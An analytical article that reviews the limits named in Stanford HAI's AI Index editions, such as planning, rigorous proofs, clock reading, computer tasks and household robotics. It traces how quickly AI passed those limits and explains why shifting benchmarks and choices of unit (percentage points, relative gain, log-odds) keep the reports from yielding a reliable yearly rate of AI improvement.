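| 2022 | Plausible inference (aNLI) | About 1 point below people | Above people by the end of 2022 | Under a year |
| 2024 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 84.3%, people 90% | 94.8% in September 2024 | 5 months at most |
| 2024 | Visual common sense (VCR) | 81.6, people 85 | 85.0 in July 2024 | 3 months |
| 2024 and 2025 | Planning | 34% of small block puzzles | 68% of much harder tasks by early 2026, best specialised program 65% | Under 2 years |
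| 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | 38.3% at the end of 2025 | Open |
| 2025 | FrontierMath | 2% | 31.3% on the hardest tier at the end of 2025 | Open |
| 2026 | Rigorous proofs | "Well below humans" | Proofs of major open problems from September 2026 | 5 months |
| 2026 | Reading analogue clocks | 50.6%, people 90.7% | Same score, from March 2026 | Open |
| 2026 | Computer tasks (OSWorld) | 66.3%, people 72.35% | 75.0% in March 2026 | Out of date on publication |
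| 2026 | Household tasks in simulation (BEHAVIOR-1K) | 12.4% | 41.2% in November 2026 | Open |

### Limits that were nearly over

The limit in Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index Report* (2022) was aNLI, a language test on which AI still trailed people. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. For instance, if a man leaves home without an umbrella and arrives at work soaked, rain is a better explanation than a late bus. People scored 9 percentage points higher than AI in 2019, but only about 1 point higher in 2021.

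The gaps in the 2024 edition were also small. AI was 5.7 points behind people on MATH and 3.4 points behind on VCR, which asks about film scenes. VCR had been on the Index's list of unsolved tests since at least 2021. Its best score rose by 6 points in 2023, the year the edition covered, and at that pace AI would close the remaining gap in about seven months. AI matched the human score in July 2024, seven months after the end of 2023.

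### Planning

The gap was much larger in planning. The 2024 edition reported that GPT-4 found correct plans for only about a third of a set of small block-stacking puzzles. A year later, Stanford HAI still listed planning among the problems that models could not reliably solve, especially when a problem was larger than those they were trained on.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on such problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight kinds of task from a 2023 planning competition, including block stacking and transport, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind. The model received a formal description of the objects, the permitted actions, the starting position and the goal. If a truck in Paris had to deliver a package to London, the plan had to list every step of loading, driving and unloading. A separate program checked each plan,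 so a plausible answer with one impossible step failed.

The researchers gave the same tasks to classical planners, programs that search systematically for a valid sequence of actions. In a second test, they replaced every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with random letters. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes clues that a language model could use.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With names scrambled |
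|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 four months apart in 2025. The improvement between them somewhat overstates the speed of progress, because GPT-4.1 answers without long reasoning and OpenAI already had reasoning models that the researchers did not test. Even so, no model from 2023 could have come close to Gemini's result.

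Gemini's training data may have included similar tasks, but recognising them does not seem to explain its success. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight kinds of task even with scrambled names. Yet scrambling the names reduced the number of tasks it solved by the same amount, seven, among those four kinds as among the other four.

Readers of the 2026 AI Index could easily miss this progress. Stanford HAI charts an earlier version of the study's results, with GPT-5 as the best model, but labels the tasks "PlanBench", the name of an older and much easier benchmark. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477 and can need more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5 solved 21 of the 45 new block tasks, or 47%, which looks like a modest gain over GPT-4's 34% on the older puzzles.

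Specialised planning software still has advantages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while LAMA, a standard classical planner, solved 34. Classical planners typically finish within seconds on a single processor, whereas a large language model needs a cluster of graphics chips. Classical planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest possible plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require. The claim that language models cannot plan is no longer true, but a delivery company would still have good reasons to use a classical planner.

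### Very hard exam questions

The 2025 edition named three tests on which AI did badly. One was Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,700 expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects. The best system answered 8.8% of them correctly. By the end of 2025 the best score had risen to 38.3%, which still left more than 1,600 questions without a correct answer.

AI had solved 2% of the problems on FrontierMath. The 2026 edition reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The two figures cover different sets of problems, so they are not directly comparable. Because the later set is harder, the difference between them probably understates the progress.

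Stanford HAI writes that both benchmarks are designed to stay difficult, which is closer to a forecast than most of its statements. But the same chapter's first finding is that models now take only months to saturate tests that were meant to last for years. The late 2025 scores also predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

The third test was BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which AI scored far below the human standard. The 2026 chapter has no section on it, so someone who reads only the AI Index would not learn whether AI has since reached that standard.

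### Rigorous proofs

In its section on MathArena, a benchmark that uses new mathematics competitions, Stanford HAI reports that the leading models matched or beat top contestants when they only had to give an answer, but were "well below humans" at writing rigorous proofs.

This statement fitted most models when HAI published it, but it was already doubtful for the best ones. The next page of the chapter describes Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, the same page reports scores of 91.9% for Google DeepMind's Aletheia, 76.7% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 35.7% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for GPT-5.1.

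#### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The question is whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

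In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, which they relied heavily on AI to produce, that the same breakdown can happen without any outside force. Terence Tao describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

Other famous problems fell in the same months:

- In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published the proof along with a version that a computer can check.
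- Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had assumed. The New York Times (2026) covered the refutation in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* and noted that the more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open.
- In November came a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.
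- On 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar (December 2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

These successes were part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder found that mathematicians and AI had in the previous six months resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, more than from 1992 to 2025.

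The proofs are also rigorous, and several have versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had written a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed mistakes in the published arguments, most of them minor.

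"Well below humans" had become plainly false for the best systems, but the systems behind these results were very different from the ones HAI had described. OpenAI used internal models for much of the work, and 10,000 agents running for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of work by a single agent. A student who asks a public chatbot for a proof doesn't have access to anything comparable.

Some mathematicians now see a different limit to AI. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal of mathematics is understanding. The AI Index has no benchmark that measures understanding.

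### Clocks and computers

The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when ClockBench, the test of reading analogue clocks, came out in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for five people. The best score on a later copy of the leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, is 39.4%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%.

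AI models were therefore already getting past this limit when HAI described it. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released three months before GPT-5.4, read 15% of the clocks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, then first on Arena, read only 8.9% correctly, so a model's skill at reading clocks had little to do with its general ranking.

When the models misread a clock, they were also further off than people, with median errors of one to three hours compared with three minutes. HAI describes an experiment that may explain this. After researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock pictures, the models improved on familiar designs but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging which way a hand was pointing. More pictures alone may not have been enough, although GPT-5.4's jump shows that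 developers found something that helped.

HAI reported that agents failed about one in three attempts at computer tasks, based mainly on the best OSWorld score of 66.3%. But OpenAI had announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. That score meant one failure in four and was above the human baseline of about 72%. The chapter includes GPT-5.4's clock score from the same month, but its OSWorld chart stops at 2025.

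A single failure rate for agents can mislead because the rate depends on the work. On τ-bench, where an agent has to help a customer while following a company's rules, the best model succeeded in 70.2% of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the agent would complete four jobs in a row only about 24% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, the best agent still fell short in nearly six in ten cases in November 2026.

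### Household robots

The main findings of the 2026 edition include the statement "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks". The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household activities, so no real robot took part. The body of the chapter correctly describes the benchmark as a simulation. The word "real" may refer to the choice of tasks, since the benchmark's creators asked people which chores they wanted robots to do.

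BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) shows that the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of the hidden test tasks. The team's *Q-score*, which gives partial credit for each goal achieved within a task, was 0.26 out of 1.

The next contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), set 100 full-length tasks in seven simulated scenes and supplied 20,000 recordings of people steering the robot through them. A team from Huawei's Noah laboratory won, according to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026). He, Ye and colleagues came second, and in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) they report a success rate of 41.2% and a Q-score of 0.615 on the official hidden test.

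Only half of the 2026 tasks come from the previous year's contest (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026), so the rise from 12.4% to 41.2% would exaggerate the progress if the new tasks were much easier. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), who won in 2025, report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that their new model had a Q-score of 0.371 on the 50 old tasks and 0.392 on all 100, which implies about 0.413 on the new ones. The new tasks were therefore only slightly easier, at least for this model, so most of the improvement in the contest is probably real.

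Larchenko and colleagues made most of their own gain, from 0.260 to 0.371 on the old tasks, by training the model for longer. They then tested OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, on 14 tasks. It averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the model they had trained for the contest. The contest model was evidently weak on those tasks, but the result is still striking because Astra was not built to control robots.

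The simulation is easier than a real kitchen because it pauses while the control program chooses the next movement, whereas a pan on a real stove keeps heating. The contest's rules therefore allow the program about 10.85 hours for each attempt at the longest task.

Results from another simulation are very uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test attempts and was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

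### Do physical tasks last longer?

In the 2026 edition, HAI writes that the chapter's hardest benchmarks are those that require acting in the real world. HAI gives a good reason why robots might improve slowly. Language models can learn from billions of pages of text, while each piece of robot training data requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation, both of which are slow and expensive.

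Past forecasts fit this view. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. The researchers also found that current Claude models often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. In scenarios designed to provoke failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models nearly always behaved well, however, when they only had to describe what they would do.

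But the AI Index itself has too few cases to establish the pattern. Its evidence on household work is one year of results from one simulated benchmark. On RLBench, another simulation, robot arms' success rate on short tasks such as stacking objects rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025. Driving is also a physical task, and by late 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week.

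Real robots have also beaten expectations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of challenges for humanoids says he expected the hardest ones to take up to 18 months. Robots completed almost all the challenges within three months, using cameras and simple grippers with no sense of touch. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) showed a real humanoid tidying a kitchen it had not seen before, with Astra choosing its actions. A demonstration gives no success rate, so it is weaker evidence than a benchmark, but tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is the kind of task that HAI's 12% suggested was far off.

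One of the longest-lasting limits in the reports is that AI can confidently state false things. The 2023 edition warned about this, and three years later HAI still describes high-confidence errors as common on Humanity's Last Exam. The editions never tracked this weakness with the same test, so they cannot show how much it has shrunk.

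## Can a yearly rate of improvement be read from the reports?

The AI Index gives no yearly rate of improvement for AI as a whole, and readers cannot calculate a reliable one from its scores. The tests change too much between editions for an average to mean much, and even on a single test the size of a gain depends on the unit. The closest figure to a general rate is the median gain of 4% that Stanford HAI calculated in the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition reported gains of 49 and 67 percentage points.

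### The median gain of 2023

For each of the 23 benchmarks in one chart, Stanford HAI calculated how much the best score had improved in the past year and how much it had improved since the benchmark's launch. Both figures are relative gains:

relative gain = (new score − old score) ÷ old score × 100%

On ImageNet, for example, the best score rose from 90.9% to 91.0% in 2022, a relative gain of 0.1%. It was 63.3% a decade earlier, which makes the ten-year relative gain 44%. Across all 23 benchmarks, the median gain was 4% over the past year and 42.4% since launch.

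Whether the two medians show a slowdown depends on how old the benchmarks were. If a benchmark was five years old, a total gain of 42.4% works out at 7.3% a year, and 4% would be well below average. If it was ten years old, the same total works out at 3.6% a year, and 4% would be slightly above average. The 23 benchmarks ranged from MMLU, which was about two years old, to ImageNet, which dated from 2009.

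The formula also gives different results depending on whether a score is expressed as an error rate or as accuracy. On VoxCeleb, a speaker-recognition test, the best error rate fell from 0.42% to 0.14%, a relative change of 67%. Expressed as accuracy, the same result is a rise from 99.58% to 99.86%, a relative change of 0.3%. In a footnote, Stanford HAI tells readers not to use the chart to compare benchmarks, because each has different parameters. The same objection applies to the median, since finding it means ranking all 23 gains against each other.

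The median was low mainly because many of the benchmarks had little room left for improvement. A system that scores 91% can improve by at most 9.9% in relative terms. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an article that accompanied the edition, says that AI was "nearly perfect" by most of the benchmarks of the time. MMLU was newer and harder, and its yearly gain was among the largest, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted in its summary of the edition. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU in March 2022, and Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% later that year, a relative gain of 11%.

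The edition came out in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers introduced MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench later that year, and the best scores on all three rose sharply in 2024. The 2023 formula gives relative gains of 32% on MMMU, 126% on GPQA and 1,530% on SWE-bench. The median is 126%, about 30 times the figure for 2022, but this doesn't mean that AI was improving 30 times as fast.

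The old benchmarks would have given the opposite impression. Most of the 15 that the 2024 edition dropped did not improve in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, so their median gain that year was zero.

### Which benchmarks stayed in the report

The table lists the benchmarks in four editions of the performance chapter, with all versions of a benchmark counted as one. It leaves out tests of training speed, as well as benchmarks that appear only in a feature box or on the human-performance chart.

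| Edition | Total | Also in the row above | Not in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | | ImageNet, STL-10, Deepfake Detection Challenge, COCO, Cityscapes, ActivityNet, FRVT, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, VQA, VCR, LibriSpeech, VoxCeleb, satisfiability, theorem proving, chemical synthesis, protein folding |
| 2023 | 21 | ImageNet, STL-10, COCO, Cityscapes, FRVT, SuperGLUE, VQA, VCR, VoxCeleb | Celeb-DF, MPII, Kvasir-SEG, CIFAR-10, Kinetics, ReClor, arXiv, PubMed, aNLI, SST-5, MMLU, Procgen |
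| 2025 | 25 | VCR, MMLU | Arena, Arena-Hard-Auto, WildBench, MixEval, Berkeley Function Calling, MTEB, MVBench, Lip Reading Sentences 2, HumanEval, SWE-bench, BigCodeBench, GSM8K, MATH, FrontierMath, MMMU, GPQA, ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam, PlanBench, VisualAgentBench, RE-Bench, GAIA, RLBench |
| 2026 | 32 | MMLU, Arena, Berkeley Function Calling, MTEB, MVBench, SWE-bench, FrontierMath, MMMU, GPQA, ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam, PlanBench, GAIA, RLBench | Video-MMMU, Video-Bench, VBench-2.0, Terminal-Bench, Vibe Code Bench, MathArena, TaxEval, MortgageTax, CorpFin, Finance Agent, CaseLaw, LegalBench, OSWorld, WebArena, MLE-bench, Cybench, τ-bench, BEHAVIOR-1K |

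Nine of the 17 benchmarks from 2021 were still in the 2023 chapter, but only two of the 21 from 2023 remained in 2025. None of the 2021 benchmarks has its own section in the 2026 edition, although ImageNet, SuperGLUE, SQuAD and VQA still appear as lines on the human-performance chart.

Fourteen of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 edition remained in the 2026 edition, but at least five of these kept their name while the questions or scoring changed. ARC-AGI, for example, uses grid puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. The best score was 87.5% in the 2025 edition, while the 84.6% in the 2026 edition is for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, so the lower score doesn't show a decline in ability. The MMLU section now charts MMLU-Pro, and the FrontierMath section charts only the hardest tier. The planning tasks have changed, and the function-calling test now takes 40%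 of its score from agent tasks. That leaves at most nine benchmarks with comparable scores in both editions.

Stanford HAI's reasons for these changes vary. It left out SQuAD in 2023 because there were no new records, and cited saturation for the 2024 omissions. In the 2025 edition, it wrote that high scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval had pushed researchers towards harder tests. Many of the 2026 additions cover professional work such as law and finance, where Stanford HAI saw growing demand for specialised tests.

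These reasons make sense for an annual survey, because readers learn little from a score that has stayed at 91% for three years. But choosing tests this way makes it harder to calculate a yearly rate of improvement. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI says the goal of its language tests is "to track where models are improving", and tests chosen for that purpose will tend to show improvement.

### How the mix changes the average

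Suppose AI systems gain 1 percentage point in a year on every old test and 30 points on every new one. A report with eight old tests and two new ones would show an average gain of 6.8 points and a median gain of 1. A report on the same systems with two old tests and eight new ones would show an average gain of 24.2 points and a median gain of 30.

According to Stanford HAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Replacing MMLU with the newer MMLU-Pro would make the same improvement look about nine times as large.

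New tests also start with low scores by design. For Humanity's Last Exam, the creators rejected questions that leading models could already answer. OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. A model may fail a question partly through bad luck and pass it on another try, so some of the early improvement on such a test could come from chance.

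### How the unit changes the answer

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.8% to 38.3%, and the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 87.7% to 93%. Which gain is larger depends on how one measures it:

| Unit | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 29.5 | 5.3 |
| Relative gain | 335% | 6% |
| Share of errors removed | 32% | 43% |
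| Gain in log-odds | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Humanity's Last Exam is far ahead in percentage points, GPQA is ahead in errors removed, and the order reverses again in log-odds.

The *log-odds* of a score compare the share of right answers with the share of wrong ones. If p is the share of right answers, the log-odds are:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% is about 1 and 88% is about 2. Psychologists use this scale in exam research because a steady rise in ability does not produce a steady rise in the percentage score. The next table follows an imaginary series of models whose log-odds rise by exactly 1.5 every year:

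| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0% | |
| 1 | 12.2% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 38.3% | 26.1 |
| 3 | 73.6% | 35.3 |
| 4 | 92.6% | 19.0 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 5.6 |

In percentage points, progress seems to accelerate for three years and then slow down, although the pace never changes. Progress on a test will therefore often seem to accelerate when scores have just left the bottom of the scale.

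The share of errors removed matters most to someone who has to find and correct a model's mistakes, while percentage points show how many more questions the model can answer. Log-odds are usually better for comparing gains from different starting scores, but they become unreliable near 100%, where a few invalid questions can make a large difference.

Part of the gap between the two tests comes from their starting points. OpenAI's o3 scored the 87.7% on GPQA, but the older o1 probably scored the 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. Since o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, starting both comparisons from o1 gives a GPQA gain of 15.7 percentage points, or 1.4 in log-odds. That is much closer to the 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam.

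Forecasts also depend on the unit. At the pace of 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 68% in 2026 if the pace is measured in percentage points (another 29.5), 58% if measured by the share of errors removed (another 32%), and 80% if measured in log-odds (another 1.9). At launch, the exam's creators thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, as Live Science reports, but the best score by then was 38.3%.

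### Did progress accelerate in 2025?

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that improvement in software engineering and computer use is "rapidly accelerating". Its example is the rise on SWE-bench Verified from 60% to nearly 100%, which conflicts with the raw scores. The chapter also reports a very large gain in the best OSWorld score, from about 12% to 66.3%, but a single gain cannot show that improvement is accelerating.

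Three prominent benchmarks have scores for 2023, 2024 and 2025:

| Benchmark | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Gain in 2024 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 48.9 points (2.4 log-odds) | 5.3 points (0.6) |
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 87.6% | 18.8 points (0.9) | 9.4 points (0.7) |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 67.3 points (4.0) | 9.2 points (0.5) |

The last SWE-bench score is the record OpenAI cited in February 2026. Gains on all three benchmarks were smaller in 2025, in both units.

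The high 2024 scores on GPQA and SWE-bench both come from o3, which OpenAI did not release until 2025. Counting o3 as a 2025 model makes the two years more similar, but progress is still slower in 2025, with a GPQA gain of 15.7 points compared with 38.5 in 2024. These scores mean that the chapter's evidence for acceleration is weak, but they do not prove that AI itself slowed down, because models were running out of room to improve on all three benchmarks.

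#### Joining tests into one scale

A better method is to link old and new tests through models scored on both. Suppose a 2024 model scores 2 log-odds higher than a 2023 model on an old test, and a 2025 model scores 1.5 log-odds higher than the 2024 model on a harder new one. If the tests measure the same ability, the total gain over two years is 3.5 log-odds, even though the 2023 and 2025 models were never scored on the same test. Statisticians use a similar method to continue a price index when shops replace old products with new ones.

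The Epoch Capabilities Index works on this principle. Epoch AI also estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. As with Arena scores, only the differences between models are meaningful.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is the human expert's time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

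#### The pace on these two measures

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The best score was 143 at the end of 2024 and 155 at the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn 2026. METR (2026) reported in January that its time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 3.3 a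 year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

Both measures show that AI now improves much faster than it did in 2023. The acceleration seems to have come in 2024, followed by a high but steady pace. The measures do not clearly support the claim that progress sped up during 2025, the year the 2026 edition covers. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025. GPT-4's score, the starting point for 2024, is uncertain by 4 or 5 points, so the two years may have been equally fast.

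Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' scores and checked how well each predicted later models' scores. They used four measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was generally a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

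WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Developers have put less effort into training models for such conditions, which may explain the difference, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

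#### Problems with measuring the pace

Even a measure built for this purpose depends on which tasks it uses. METR found that the trend in time horizons was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had to estimate how long the rest would take. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The later update added longer tasks, which was necessary but also changed the test.

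The unit matters for time horizons too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly within the 2-to-30-minute range without the model becoming much more capable. This cannot explain the recent growth, because GPT-5 was already past that range in 2025.

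There are signs that progress accelerated further in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is wide, and the estimate covers only one company. We can't yet check it against the AI Index, because the latest edition describes 2025.

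A yearly report is also a slow way to detect such changes. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulations assumed that the pace changed all at once, and Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

### Rates that the reports do contain

The AI Index does give yearly rates for some quantities that have no upper limit. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI reported that the computing power per dollar of each year's median graphics chip had doubled every 1.5 years since 2003. In the latest year it grew by a factor of 1.4, a slower rate that would double it in about two years.

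The 2026 AI Index reports that the amount of text a model can accept at once has grown almost 30-fold a year since mid-2023. On two tests of long texts, the length that leading models could handle with 80% accuracy grew even faster, about 250-fold in nine months.

A yearly rate makes sense for the length of text a model can accept, because two million words is twice as long as one million and length has no maximum. But these figures do not measure overall capability. Stanford HAI warns that accepting a longer text does not mean understanding it better.

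### What the scores can be used for

The scores are good evidence of when AI first passed a particular level on a particular test. For example, o3 passed the human baseline on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Giving only the year is usually safest, because some charts have just one point per year.

The scores can also show how much AI improved on one test between two years, if the questions stayed the same and the best score was far from the maximum. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, the best score rose from almost 0% in 2024 to 31.3% at the end of 2025.

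Comparing scores from different years requires similar test conditions. On the ARC-AGI-2 chart, GPT-5.2 scores 43.3% with one setting and 72.9% in a system that refines its answers. The underlying model is the same, but the difference of almost 30 points is as large as the year's gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

The end date can matter just as much. By 12 February 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 38.3% to 48.4%, according to Live Science. Including the first six weeks of 2026 increases the gain from 29.5 points to almost 40.

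The scores do not support a claim like "AI improved by 30% in 2025". They also cannot show that AI improved faster in one year than in another if the two years' averages come from different tests. Short-term gains are especially unsuitable for calculating a yearly rate. On MathArena, the best score rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. At that pace, it would rise by about 168 percentage points in a year, which is impossible because the maximum score is 100%.
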